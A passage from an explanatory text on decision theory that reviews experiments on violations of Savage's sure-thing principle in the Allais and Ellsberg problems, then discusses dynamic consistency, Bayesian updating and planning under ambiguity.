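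The effect in the prisoner's dilemma is too large for any mixture of consistent players to produce, unless they think their own choice is evidence about the other player's. Croson's result suggests that players haven't thought through the other player's possible moves, rather than that they are trying to influence those moves.

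## Do people stand by their violations?

People who refuse the second bet, or who cooperate when they don't know the other player's move, may not have thought through each possible case. If so, some would change their choice once they had. A choice they would take back is weak evidence against the sure-thing principle. The evidence is stronger if they keep the choice after seeing that it conflicts with the principle, though people can also persist in an error.

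Ellsberg's colleagues who kept their violations knew the argument against them, and Tversky and Shafir's students mostly followed the principle when they saw their own answers together. Neither case was a careful test of whether people change their minds. Allais had hinted that an experiment could show by itself whether its subjects were rational. Mongin (2017) describes a few papers from the 1970s that followed this up by asking people for their reasons, and he recommends reviving the method. In 2010 Gilboa proposed a similar standard, under which one explains the axiom to people who have violated it and sees whether they want to change their choices.

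### Arguing with the violators

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. They then showed each person written arguments for choosing the other way, whether they had violated Savage's postulate or obeyed it, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the sample was small and the money imaginary, but they report that newer experiments with real money reached the same conclusion.

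In one of these, at the University of Osnabrück, 147 people answered 30 questions about lotteries online. Two of the questions made up an Allais problem with 100 tickets, in which tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery you chose. Each person then saw their two answers and an argument against them, and answered again. One answer, picked at random from all those a person gave, determined what they were paid.

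| First answers | People | Argument they read | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated P2 | 60 | for obeying it | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed P2 | 87 | for violating it, as Allais did | 33 (38%) |

The two groups of switchers were almost the same size, so 61 people violated P2 the second time, about as many as the first. The first time, people violated P2 in both directions about equally often, but the second time 50 of the 61 showed Allais's pattern, in which people take the safer lottery when the shared tickets pay well and the riskier one when they don't.

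The experimenters concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from obeying P2 to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But 87 people had read Allais's argument, while at most 42 people with Allais's pattern had read Savage's. At least 38% of those who read Savage's argument therefore switched, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's.

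It is also hard to tell how many people would have switched without reading anything. When Kocher and colleagues asked the same question about two bags twice, 27% of people changed their answer. Someone who changes each of two answers that often will move between obeying and violating P2 about 39% of the time. The problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the case for violating P2 led to little more switching than asking again would have, and the case for obeying it to somewhat more. A group that answered twice without reading anything would have shown how many people switch anyway.

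### Letting people choose the rule first

People who read an experimenter's argument may feel pressure to agree with it. To avoid this, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people at Ohio State University, mostly students, which rules they liked before showing them any lotteries. Participants could let a rule choose for them in a problem they hadn't seen yet, or make that choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries, and if their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

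One of the six rules, *branch independence*, is close to P2 for known chances. If two lotteries give the same chance of the same prize, replacing that prize with another in both shouldn't reverse your preference between them. Another rule, *independence*, is related to P2. If you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each rule, which nobody has a good reason to follow, to see how many people would accept anything that looked like a rule.

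People liked the real rules. About 82% accepted branch independence, and 15% accepted its reverse. But accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Across all the rules, people violated the ones they had accepted 30% of the time and the ones they had not accepted 24% of the time.

The table shows what people did about the conflicts. A few did something else, such as changing their lottery choices in a way that still broke the rule.

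| Rule they had accepted and broken | Conflicts | Changed the lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

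Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the rule. By that measure, 12 of the 22 violations of branch independence were mistakes, and nobody gave up the rule. This is the best evidence in these experiments for Savage's view of his postulates, but there isn't much of it.

The last two rows are more troubling. In the online version, with 500 people, those who had accepted the reversed rule changed their lottery choices to match it exactly as often as people changed theirs to match the real rule. It's hard to believe they were correcting errors. They may have seen a conflict on the screen and removed it whichever way was easiest. People with lower scores on a reasoning test were also more likely to change their lottery choices than to drop the real rule, while people with higher scores did the two about equally often.

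Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people were reliably more willing to correct violations of the real rule than of its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Neither is related to P2. They found no such effect for independence or branch independence, and suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. For branch independence, though, they compared only 22 conflicts with 8, too few to show whether there is an effect.

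Herweg and colleagues changed the design by leaving out the reversed rules, which they thought made the real rules look good by comparison. They also showed the lotteries ticket by ticket, so people could see when they might regret a choice, and let everyone reconsider, including people who had never accepted the rule. Their main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four rules. Only about 40% accepted branch independence, about half the share in Ohio, and about 40% violated it at least once.

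A violation counted as intentional if the person kept it and didn't want the rule at the end, and as a mistake if the person corrected it and did want the rule. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional, and the rest were mistakes. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes when branch independence was considered on its own.

That count probably overstates how many people had made up their minds. Someone who had turned down a rule, broken it and then changed nothing was counted as violating it intentionally. To be counted as making a mistake, a person had to press a button and revise their answers. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and people get tired of revising. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that charged people $1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33% of the first conflicts unchanged and 65% of the last ones.

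So the share of people who stand by their violations seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. All of these experiments except Slovic and Tversky's used known chances, so they bear much more on Allais's problem than on Ellsberg's. The closest equivalent for urns is the experiment in which Halevy taught people to combine two-stage lotteries and a minority still weren't neutral towards ambiguity.

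### Asking about the colours that matter

In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) described the same urn bets in another way, without trying to persuade anyone, and checked whether people made the same choices.

They used Ellsberg's three-colour urn, but replaced the black balls with yellow ones and the yellow balls with blue ones. In the standard form, you first choose between winning $10 if the ball is red or blue and winning $10 if it is yellow or blue. You then choose between $10 on red and $10 on yellow. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is blue, so your choice matters only if it is red or yellow.

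In the *contingent* form, the experimenters tell you that you will get $10 if the ball is blue, then ask whether you want to win on red or on yellow if it is not. For the other pair, they tell you that blue pays nothing and ask the same question. The payoffs are the same as in the standard form, and you decide before anyone draws a ball, so you also have the same information.

Esponda and Vespa say that people violate the sure-thing principle if they answer the two forms differently. This differs slightly from the informal principle, which concerns what you would prefer after *learning* that the ball isn't blue, whereas their subjects only imagined it. Still, maxmin, Choquet expected utility and the smooth model can't explain why anyone would answer the two forms differently, because these models rank acts and both forms describe the same acts.

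The experiments had 1,164 participants. In the main one, each person saw one problem in one form, in groups of about 60. In the standard form of the urn problem, 57.7% violated P2 (50.9% showed Ellsberg's pattern and 6.8% the reverse), compared with 27.8% in the contingent form. The biggest change was in the question where blue pays, with 25.4% betting on red in the standard form and 52.4% in the contingent form.

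Esponda and Vespa did the same with four other problems. In one, an election, you and two computers vote on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with seven white balls and three black ones, and you win $5 if the majority is right. Both computers vote white if the ball is white, but if it is black, one votes white and the other votes black. Your vote matters only if the ball is black, so you should vote black, but most people vote white, the more common colour.

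| Problem | Error or violation | Standard form | Contingent form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn | violating P2 | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, with a shared prize | violating P2 | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Allais, with all chances scaled down | reversing a preference between two prizes | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Auction | bidding too high | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Election | voting for the commoner colour | 84.8% | 46.0% |

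The rate fell by about half or more in four of the five problems. Only two of the five test P2, however, and the rate fell in just one of them. It rose in the other, the Allais problem from Savage's book with larger prizes, but the rise was not statistically significant. In a version with real prizes of $10 and $20, about 40% of people violated P2 in each form, but Allais's own pattern fell from 29.3% to 10.0% and the opposite pattern rose from 10.3% to 31.7%. Thinking about the tickets that matter seems to have removed Allais's reason for violating P2 and left people inconsistent for some other reason.

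### How much of this is a failure to think?

Esponda and Vespa conclude that many apparent preferences, including much of what looks like ambiguity aversion, come from *failures of contingent thinking*. People don't imagine themselves in a situation that hasn't happened, such as "the ball isn't blue", even when their choice matters only in that situation. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, use the term when people choose well if a problem directs their attention to the relevant cases, but not if they have to find those cases themselves. This is close to Shafir and Tversky's explanation of the two-stage gamble.

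To test the idea further, Esponda and Vespa gave 71 people a third version, telling them that blue would pay $10 whichever bet they chose but not asking them to imagine that the ball wasn't blue. With the urn, 43.7% violated P2, which was significantly more than in the contingent form but not significantly fewer than in the standard form. Esponda and Vespa infer that pointing out the payoffs isn't enough and that people have to be asked to imagine the case.

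That seems right for the election, where the error rate fell only from 84.8% to 77.5% in the third version, compared with 46.0% in the contingent form. For the urn, the third version's error rate of 43.7% is almost halfway between the other two figures. With groups this small, pointing out the payoffs could easily account for half of the improvement. The 71 people also came from a different university, although Esponda and Vespa adjusted for differences such as risk aversion and field of study.

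Another 131 people answered every problem in both forms, with all the standard forms first. This shows who changed:

- 36.6% violated P2 with the standard urn but obeyed it in the contingent form.
- 13% did the opposite.
- 72.5% gave a different answer to at least one of the two urn questions.

The last figure, nearly three quarters, is the top of a range that starts at 19.9%, for the auction. It probably overstates the share of people who fail to think through the urn, because it also counts some whose answers were just unsteady. Anyone who changes 27% of their answers when asked again, as Kocher and colleagues' participants did, will change at least one of two answers 47% of the time. The auction had only one question, which gave people fewer chances to differ. The comparison between separate groups is better evidence, because unsteady answers affect both forms and can't easily explain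 a fall of 30 points.

The 13% who moved the other way don't fit the simple view that thinking clearly leads people to obey P2. Esponda and Vespa accept that some people may really want to violate it, and that the contingent form may reveal this. In a longer experiment with several versions of each problem, people who obeyed P2 with the urn also tended to obey it in the Allais problem when the problems were in the contingent form (a correlation of 0.48). There was no reliable correlation in the standard form. This suggests that the contingent answers reflect something more stable about people than the standard answers do.

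### What a defender of ambiguity aversion can reply

Defenders of these violations can point to the 27.8% of people who still violated P2 when the experimenters had done most of the reasoning for them. Some of these violations will be careless errors, but the rate is still about half the original.

A better reply is that someone can obey P2 and still dislike ambiguity. Suppose you dislike unknown chances and think only about red and yellow, as the contingent form asks you to. There are 30 red balls and between 0 and 60 yellow ones. If the ball isn't blue, the chance that it is red is at least one third, while the chance that it is yellow could be zero. A cautious person will pick red, and will pick it again in the other question, because only the prize on blue has changed. These choices satisfy P2, and they are what someone who dislikes ambiguity but ignores irrelevant cases would choose.

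The figures are compatible with this. In the standard form, 18.6% of people bet on red in both questions. In the contingent form at least 24.6% did, and the share would be about 45% if the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern was as rare as in the standard form. So the contingent form may have led many people to express their caution in a way that a test of P2 can't detect. Experimenters can't tell these people apart from those who expect few yellow balls unless they also offer bets with known chances.

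A defender can also ask why the contingent answer should count as the real one. Someone who bets on "yellow or blue" may do so for the good reason that exactly 60 balls will win. The contingent form splits this bet in two, which makes that fact harder to see. Esponda and Vespa reply that people could still keep the whole picture in mind in the contingent form, so their failure to do so is more plausibly explained by difficulty than by preference. But the same could be said of the standard form, where people have everything they need to ignore blue. Niederle and Vespa acknowledge that a difference between two answers doesn't show which is closer to what the person wants, though researchers often assume it is the answer to the simpler problem. They add that nobody has directly tested whether people want to follow the sure-thing principle.

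Crockett and colleagues found much stronger ambiguity aversion in the two-colour problem, which has no shared colour for people to ignore. So people's failure to imagine that the ball is not blue can't fully explain the aversion.

One experiment could test whether people's choices depend on how the options are described and also ask which choices they stand by. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people to choose between lotteries under different descriptions, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them revise. On average, the revised choices followed the independence rule more closely. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, 131 people answered both forms of the urn problem. Most contradicted themselves at least once, but they weren't asked which answer they wanted to keep.

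## Bayesian updating and planning when P2 fails

Ellsberg's subjects bet once, before anyone drew a ball. If news arrives between a first choice and a second, people who violate P2 can have preferences afterward that conflict with their original plan.

P2 follows from dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan you preferred beforehand, and consequentialism, which means ignoring what can no longer happen. To see why, let *f* and *g* be acts, and let *h* and *h′* be two ways of filling in the payoffs outside *E*:

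1. By dynamic consistency, you prefer *fEh* to *gEh* in advance if and only if you would prefer *f* to *g* on learning *E*, when *h* is what you would otherwise have got.
2. By consequentialism, your preference on learning *E* stays the same if *h′* replaces *h*.
3. By dynamic consistency again, you have that preference if and only if you prefer *fEh′* to *gEh′* in advance.

The argument also assumes that you judge a plan only by the act it amounts to, however many steps it takes.

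### Where Bayes' rule comes in

Suppose you know that an urn holds 30 red, 20 black and 40 yellow balls, and that you value money in proportion to its amount. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth 30/90 × $100 = $33.33, and a bet that pays $120 on black is worth 20/90 × $120 = $26.67. If you then learn that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of 3/5 and black 2/5, so the bets are worth $60 and $48. Updating divides both values by the probability of "not yellow", so their order can't change. If you had instead judged red and black equally likely after learning this, the bets would be worth $50 and $60, and you would drop your plan to bet on red.

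Epstein and Schneider (2003) state the general result in *Recursive multiple-priors* that people who maximise expected utility after every piece of news are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule.

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, replaced P2 with dynamic consistency and kept the rest of Savage's framework. They showed that a person must still bet as if they had one probability distribution, and must update it by Bayes' rule. This allows Allais's choices, where people know the chances, but not Ellsberg's. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived both expected utility and Bayes' rule from conditions on preferences before and after news, and gave the first explicit proof of how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related when all probabilities are subjective.

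### The three-colour urn in two steps

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A bettor who follows maxmin, which scores each bet by its worst case, wins $100 if the ball drawn is yellow, and she can choose to win on red or on black as well. In advance, "black or yellow" guarantees her a 2/3 chance of winning and "red or yellow" only 1/3, so she plans to choose black.

A helper now draws a ball, looks at it and tells her that it isn't yellow. She updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. If the urn has *n* black balls, the chance of red is 30/(30 + *n*) and the chance of black is *n*/(30 + *n*). Since *n* can be anything from 0 to 60, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3.

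| Her bet | Worst case in advance | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red, with yellow also paying | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, with yellow also paying | 2/3 | 0 |

So she switches to red. The news gave her no reason to think worse of black, because the ratio of black to red in each distribution is the same as before. But every missing black ball means one more yellow ball, so the prize on yellow insured her against a shortage of black balls. She loses that insurance when she learns that the ball isn't yellow.

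If she sees this coming, she knows that she won't carry out her plan to bet on black and will end up with "red or yellow", which guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning. If the helper agreed to stay silent until she had bet, she would have a 2/3 chance. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she would pay up to $33.33 for the silence. Under expected utility, free news never has a negative value, because you can always act as you would have without it. She can't rely on doing that, because she knows the news will change her choice.

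The same thing happens in the smooth model, with the square root and the two equally likely urns used earlier. "Black or yellow" is the better bet in advance. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, the urn with 60 black balls has a probability of 3/4. A bet on red is then as good as a known 0.47 chance of winning, while a bet on black is only as good as a known 0.38 chance.

People can also abandon their plans when all the chances are known. As Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Howard Raiffa showed this in 1968 by presenting the Allais choices in two steps. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 in advance may learn that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. They must then choose between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, and if they take the certain money, they abandon their plan.

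### Other ways to update a set of distributions

Instead of updating every distribution, the chooser can update only those under which the news was most likely, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993. "Not yellow" is most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so the maxmin chooser would then be sure that there are 60 black balls and would bet on black, as planned. But if yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red, which guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning while black guarantees none, and the same rule would make her switch to black.

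| What she keeps after "not yellow" | Worst case for red | Worst case for black | New bet | Plan she breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every distribution | 1/3 | 0 | red | black, when yellow pays $100 |
| Only those that made the news most likely | 1/3 | 2/3 | black | red, when yellow pays nothing |

Any rule that ignores the prize on yellow will make her break one of her plans. She plans to pick different colours in the two problems, but the problems are identical after the news, so under such a rule she has to pick the same colour in both.

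There is still a good argument for updating every distribution. Suppose she counts one act as better than another only when it is better under all the distributions in her set, and otherwise has no opinion. These unanimous judgments obey P2, because the judgments under each single distribution do. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) cites a result by Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci that dynamic consistency and consequentialism, applied to such judgments, require her to update each distribution by Bayes' rule. In the urn example, the conflict comes from the comparisons that the distributions disagree about, which maxmin settles by the worst case.

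### Planning around a later choice

Lotito describes three ways to deal with a preference that you know will reverse, using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, and would least like to become an addict. But anyone who tries the drug will be addicted by the time they have to stop, and will then want to continue. A *naive* chooser ignores this and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees it and never starts. A *resolute* chooser resolves to stop, tries the drug, and then does stop.

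Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, builds a problem of this kind from Ellsberg's urn. A yellow ball pays $100 whatever the chooser does. The maxmin chooser can either take a safe $50 if the ball is red or black, or wait to learn whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, choose whether red or black pays $100.

| Type of chooser | What she does at first | What she ends up with | Guaranteed value |
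|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | waits, planning on black | red or yellow | $33.33 |
| Sophisticated | takes the safe option | $50, or $100 on yellow | $50 |
| Resolute | waits, planning on black | black or yellow | $66.67 |

If yellow pays nothing, all three types wait and bet on red, because the safe option then guarantees only $16.67.

Naive choosers can also lose money for certain. Suppose one holds a ticket that pays on red or yellow and will pay $1 to swap it for a ticket on black or yellow. If she then hears that the ball isn't yellow, she will pay another $1 to swap black for red. She ends up with the payoffs she started with, less $1 if the ball is yellow or $2 if it isn't. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) say in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that violations of dynamic consistency usually allow someone to build a series of trades like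 this.

Sophisticated choosers avoid the trap, because they reject any plan they know they won't carry out and pick the best of the rest. Economists call this *consistent planning*, and the idea goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s. They have often described it as a game between a person's present and future selves, which is awkward for a theory about one individual. Siniscalchi shows that you can do without the extra selves. In the urn problem with $100 on yellow, you ask the chooser in advance to compare three arrangements for the second step:

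- She can bet only on black.
- She can bet only on red.
- She can bet on either.

She prefers the first to the second, but is indifferent between the second and the third. Being able to bet on black is therefore worth nothing to her when she can also bet on red. The only explanation is that she expects to pick red, so her present preferences reveal what she will want later.

The method works for any model of choice and any updating rule, but it makes her result depend on the order of events, even when the acts she could achieve are the same. Siniscalchi also has to treat ties separately. If the axiom for sophistication also covered ties, it would bring back a form of P2 in nearly all the usual models, which would rule out Ellsberg's choices.

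### Sticking to the plan

Resolute choosers satisfy dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. The economist Mark Machina argued for this in 1989, and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed the resolute approach a year later. On their view, someone who violates P2 cares about what else might have happened, and has no reason to stop caring after learning what did happen. Bleichrodt and colleagues mention health care, where policy makers may care about how a decision came about as well as its outcome.

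A maxmin chooser can stick to her plan by letting it determine which distributions she updates. If she planned to bet on "black or yellow", she could update only the distributions with at least 30 black balls. After she learns "not yellow", black has a chance of at least 1/2 and red of at least 1/3, so she still bets on black. If yellow paid nothing and she planned to bet on red, she could update all the distributions and still bet on red. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff worked out rules of this general kind for maxmin in 2007.

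That keeps every plan intact, but her opinion about an urn after she gets news depends on a prize she can no longer win. Savochkin and colleagues compare this to a framing effect, where people respond to irrelevant details of how someone presents a problem.

Giving up consequentialism also makes it harder to solve a problem one branch at a time, because the best choice on one branch depends on what the plan pays on the others. Grant and colleagues ask when you can still do this by checking, for each branch of a plan, whether you would change your choice there with the other branches held fixed. They prove that a plan that passes every check is guaranteed to be the best when judged in advance if and only if your preferences satisfy decomposability, the weaker relative of P2 that their wind-farm investor obeyed. The investor can therefore find her best plan this way, although she violates P2.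 The maxmin chooser sometimes can't, as the experiment below illustrates.

### Fitting the distributions to the news

Epstein and Schneider keep both conditions and restrict the set of distributions instead. In the urn problem, the chooser learns whether the ball is yellow. Let α be the probability that it isn't, and ρ the probability that it is red if it isn't yellow. In the original set, α and ρ each range from 1/3 to 1, but more black balls mean a higher α and a lower ρ. Epstein and Schneider require the set to include every combination of these values, which makes it *rectangular*. They prove that a maxmin chooser is dynamically consistent if and only if her set is rectangular and she updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

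To make the original set rectangular, you have to add combinations such as α = 1/3 with ρ = 1/3. This combination gives red a probability of αρ = 1/9, or 10 balls out of 90, although she knows that 30 are red. At the other extreme, α = 1 with ρ = 1 makes every ball red.

| Bet | Guarantee with the original set | Guarantee with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| II: black | 0 | 0 |
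| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

She now prefers I to II and III to IV, so P2 holds for this event and she would not break her plan. But she no longer makes Ellsberg's choices, and she has had to treat the known number of red balls as unknown.

Not every rectangular set is absurd. Suppose the news is whether the ball is red. The chance of red is 1/3 in every distribution, and the chance of black among the remaining balls can be anything from 0 to 1, so the original set is already rectangular. She can then make Ellsberg's choices and still carry out all her plans. Whether a set is rectangular depends on the sequence of news she expects. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency can be limiting, but think it is intuitive in a wide range of situations.

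The smooth model is more restricted. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, when you learn which of two events happened, it satisfies both conditions in only three cases. Either you are sure of the chance of each event, or you are sure of the chances within each event, or your dislike of ambiguity stays the same when every payoff rises by the same amount of utility. In the third case, your beliefs must also meet a condition much like rectangularity. The square root used above doesn't produce this constant dislike of ambiguity.

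### Sunk costs and unwelcome news

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think these difficulties discredit the whole approach. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft published in revised form the next year, they argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

Their first example, adapted here to Ellsberg's urn with invented amounts, concerns money already spent. A maxmin chooser can pay $20 for a bet that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on red or black to win $100.

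| Plan | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, then red | $33.33 |
| Don't pay, then black | $0 |
| Pay, then red | $13.33 |
| Pay, then black | $46.67 |

If she is dynamically consistent, she pays and then bets on black. If she had not been able to pay, she would have bet on red. By the time she bets, the $20 is gone, the ball isn't yellow, and she has the same options as if she hadn't paid. Her bet therefore depends on a sunk cost, which economics teachers train their students to ignore.

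Al-Najjar and Weinstein's second objection is that a chooser who foresees her own switch will avoid information, as the maxmin chooser does when she pays not to receive it. They also object to rules under which her plan determines which distributions she updates. In Savage's theory, beliefs change only in response to facts, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that something that changes for other reasons shouldn't count as a belief.

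Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an earlier version of Gilboa's test of rationality, from his work with Schmeidler, which counts behavior as irrational if the person is embarrassed when it is analyzed for them. They argue that a person might pass this test for the single bets on the urn but would be embarrassed by what those choices lead to over time. They explain the Ellsberg choices as a habit that people carry over from ordinary life, where an opponent may have manipulated the odds, to experiments where nobody has.

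Siniscalchi replied to the paper in *Two out of three ain't bad*, arguing that these implications come from trade-offs that arise naturally once there is ambiguity. A modeller can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full generality about attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three, although "she can have a little bit of each".

His 2011 paper also gives a simple reason for refusing free information: the chooser wants to avoid the opportunity to act on it. If she had to hand in her bet before hearing whether the ball was yellow, the news would do her no harm, and she would have no reason to pay to avoid it. If she waits for the news before betting, she gains information but loses her commitment to black, which she values more. Hammond's potential addict turns down an option for a similar reason. The comparison isn't perfect, since a drug changes what the addict wants, while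 the bettor wants the same $100 throughout and has only learned something.

The two charges also apply to different people. A sophisticated chooser refuses information but ignores sunk costs, since her later bet depends only on what can still happen. A resolute chooser takes sunk costs into account but never needs to refuse information, because she can carry out her original plan after hearing it. So nobody has to accept every absurdity on the list, but anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices will have to accept at least one when certain kinds of news are coming. Whether they would be embarrassed by this is an empirical question, and the kind of evidence needed to answer it is scarce even for the single bets.

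In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) accepts that models of ambiguity aversion haven't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust choices. Which choices are robust depends on the options available, so he thinks such a person can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

### What people do when news arrives

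Bleichrodt and colleagues tested both conditions with the 157 people in Rotterdam whose attitudes to ambiguity they had measured. Their second bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 of them red and the other 134 blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. People chose one colour to win if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even.

Someone who picks blue for odd and yellow for even, or the reverse, wins on 67 cards whatever the mix, because each blue card missing from the odd cards means one more yellow card among the even ones. Picking red both times wins on 66. After people had chosen, they heard whether the winning card was odd or even, and then chose a colour again. Hearing this gave them no information about the colour, but it removed the hedge. If the card is odd, blue wins on an unknown number of the 100 odd cards, and red wins on 33.

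A dynamically consistent person picks the colour they had planned for that kind of card, whereas a consequentialist ignores the plan and picks the colour they chose in a simple bet on a similar bag.

| Group | People | Satisfied dynamic consistency | Satisfied consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 157 | 66% | 73% |
| Ambiguity averse | 51 | 53% | 74% |
| Ambiguity neutral | 66 | 79% | 79% |

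Ambiguity-averse people violated dynamic consistency nearly twice as often as they violated consequentialism (*p* = 0.04). Ambiguity-neutral people violated the two principles equally often, and about two thirds of them satisfied both, as expected utility with Bayes' rule requires.

The clearest evidence comes from the ambiguity-averse people who had chosen a hedge. Seventeen of them (77%) switched to red after hearing the number, and four (18%) kept their planned colour. Only 10% of the ambiguity-neutral people who had hedged switched to red.

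The overall figures are harder to interpret. Nineteen ambiguity-averse people satisfied both conditions, which the theory seems to forbid, but 18 of them had chosen red for both kinds of card and so had no hedge to lose. In all, 43 people chose red for both, although this wins on one card fewer than the hedge. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these people were taking a mental shortcut, and that counting them as consistent overstates dynamic consistency. If they are kept in the total but not counted as consistent, the share who kept to their plans falls to 39%. If they are left out altogether, the share is 54%, or 61 of the remaining 114 people.

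The choices of those 43 people also illustrate the theorem of Grant and colleagues. Suppose a maxmin chooser plans on red both times and checks one branch at a time. Changing only the odd cards to blue would give her an unknown number of winning cards, possibly as few as 34, and changing only the even cards to yellow would be no better. She would make neither change, although making both would guarantee her 67 winning cards. A person who checks a plan branch by branch can therefore keep choosing red without using any mental shortcut.

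The test of dynamic consistency was also stricter than the test of consequentialism. Bleichrodt and colleagues counted 17 people who swapped blue for yellow between the simple bet and the final one as consequentialist, since they might have thought the colours equally likely. But they counted the same kind of swap between plan and final choice against dynamic consistency. The test of consequentialism also depends on people having seen the two bags as alike. Only 5 cents in expected winnings separated red from the alternatives, so people had little reason to think hard.

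The result agrees with an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), who asked people to imagine the news. There too, about 73% satisfied consequentialism, and 32% satisfied dynamic consistency. Together the experiments suggest that a description of how ambiguity-averse people behave should drop dynamic consistency rather than consequentialism. They don't show whether people plan around their later choices, because nobody in Rotterdam knew in advance that the news was coming or that they would choose twice.

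### What the coin problem adds

Suppose one of the 17 people who gave up their hedge had picked blue for odd and yellow for even. On hearing "odd" they preferred red to blue. They would presumably have preferred red to yellow on hearing "even", though each person heard only one of the two pieces of news. Yet beforehand they preferred the hedge to red in both cases. Ellsberg's original subjects had no chance to show this pattern, which violates the informal sure-thing principle as well as P2. It has the same form as accepting the second coin bet after a win and after a loss but refusing it without knowing the result of the first.

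Tversky and Shafir's 98 students said what they would do after a win and after a loss. The coin problem states the first result and asks for a choice, so these choices don't have to be inferred from preferences between acts. Twenty-six students refused the second gamble only when they didn't know the first result, so they would have reversed their advance choice whichever way the coin had landed. But the results were imaginary, and the pattern has the weaknesses already described. A better test would copy the one in Rotterdam, with each person choosing in advance, watching a real toss and then choosing again.

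Even if the pattern is real, it is a different kind of conflict from the ambiguity-averse bettor's. She can foresee her switch to red and still prefer the hedge, because it guarantees her one more winning card. The student gets nothing comparable by refusing the gamble, since all the chances are known and accepting is the better choice after either result. The students in the holiday problem don't act like people planning around a later choice either. A sophisticated chooser with an urn would pay to avoid the news, but many of these students paid $5 to wait for an exam result that, for most students, wouldn't have changed the decision.

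## Is it irrational to violate P2?

The ambiguity-averse bettor violates P2 to get a guaranteed number of winning balls. Savage's defenders think this is a mistake, and they usually begin with the argument that makes P2 look obvious.

### Reasoning by cases

Ellsberg gives this argument as one rationale for P2. Suppose you prefer a bet on red to a bet on black when yellow pays nothing.

1. If you learned that the ball wasn't yellow, you would prefer red to black, whatever yellow would have paid.
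2. If you learned that it was yellow, you would be indifferent, because both bets pay the same.
3. If you would prefer one option on learning that an event happened, and be indifferent on learning that it didn't, you should prefer that option without knowing.

You should therefore prefer red to black whatever yellow pays, as P2 requires. Step 3 is the informal sure-thing principle, and step 1 is consequentialism, which lets you ignore what yellow would have paid.

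Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to reject one of these steps. If she rejects step 3, she can explain that a prize on yellow protects her bet on black against a shortage of black balls. Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, the published version of his 1962 thesis, compares this with Allais's problem, where changing the shared payoff turns a gamble into a certainty. In the urn, changing it turns a bet with unknown chances into one with known chances.

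The economist Paul Samuelson gave the best-known argument that the shared column can't matter. The value of butter may depend on whether you have bread, because you eat them together. But the ball can't be both black and yellow, so you will never get both the black prize and the yellow prize, and neither can make the other more valuable.

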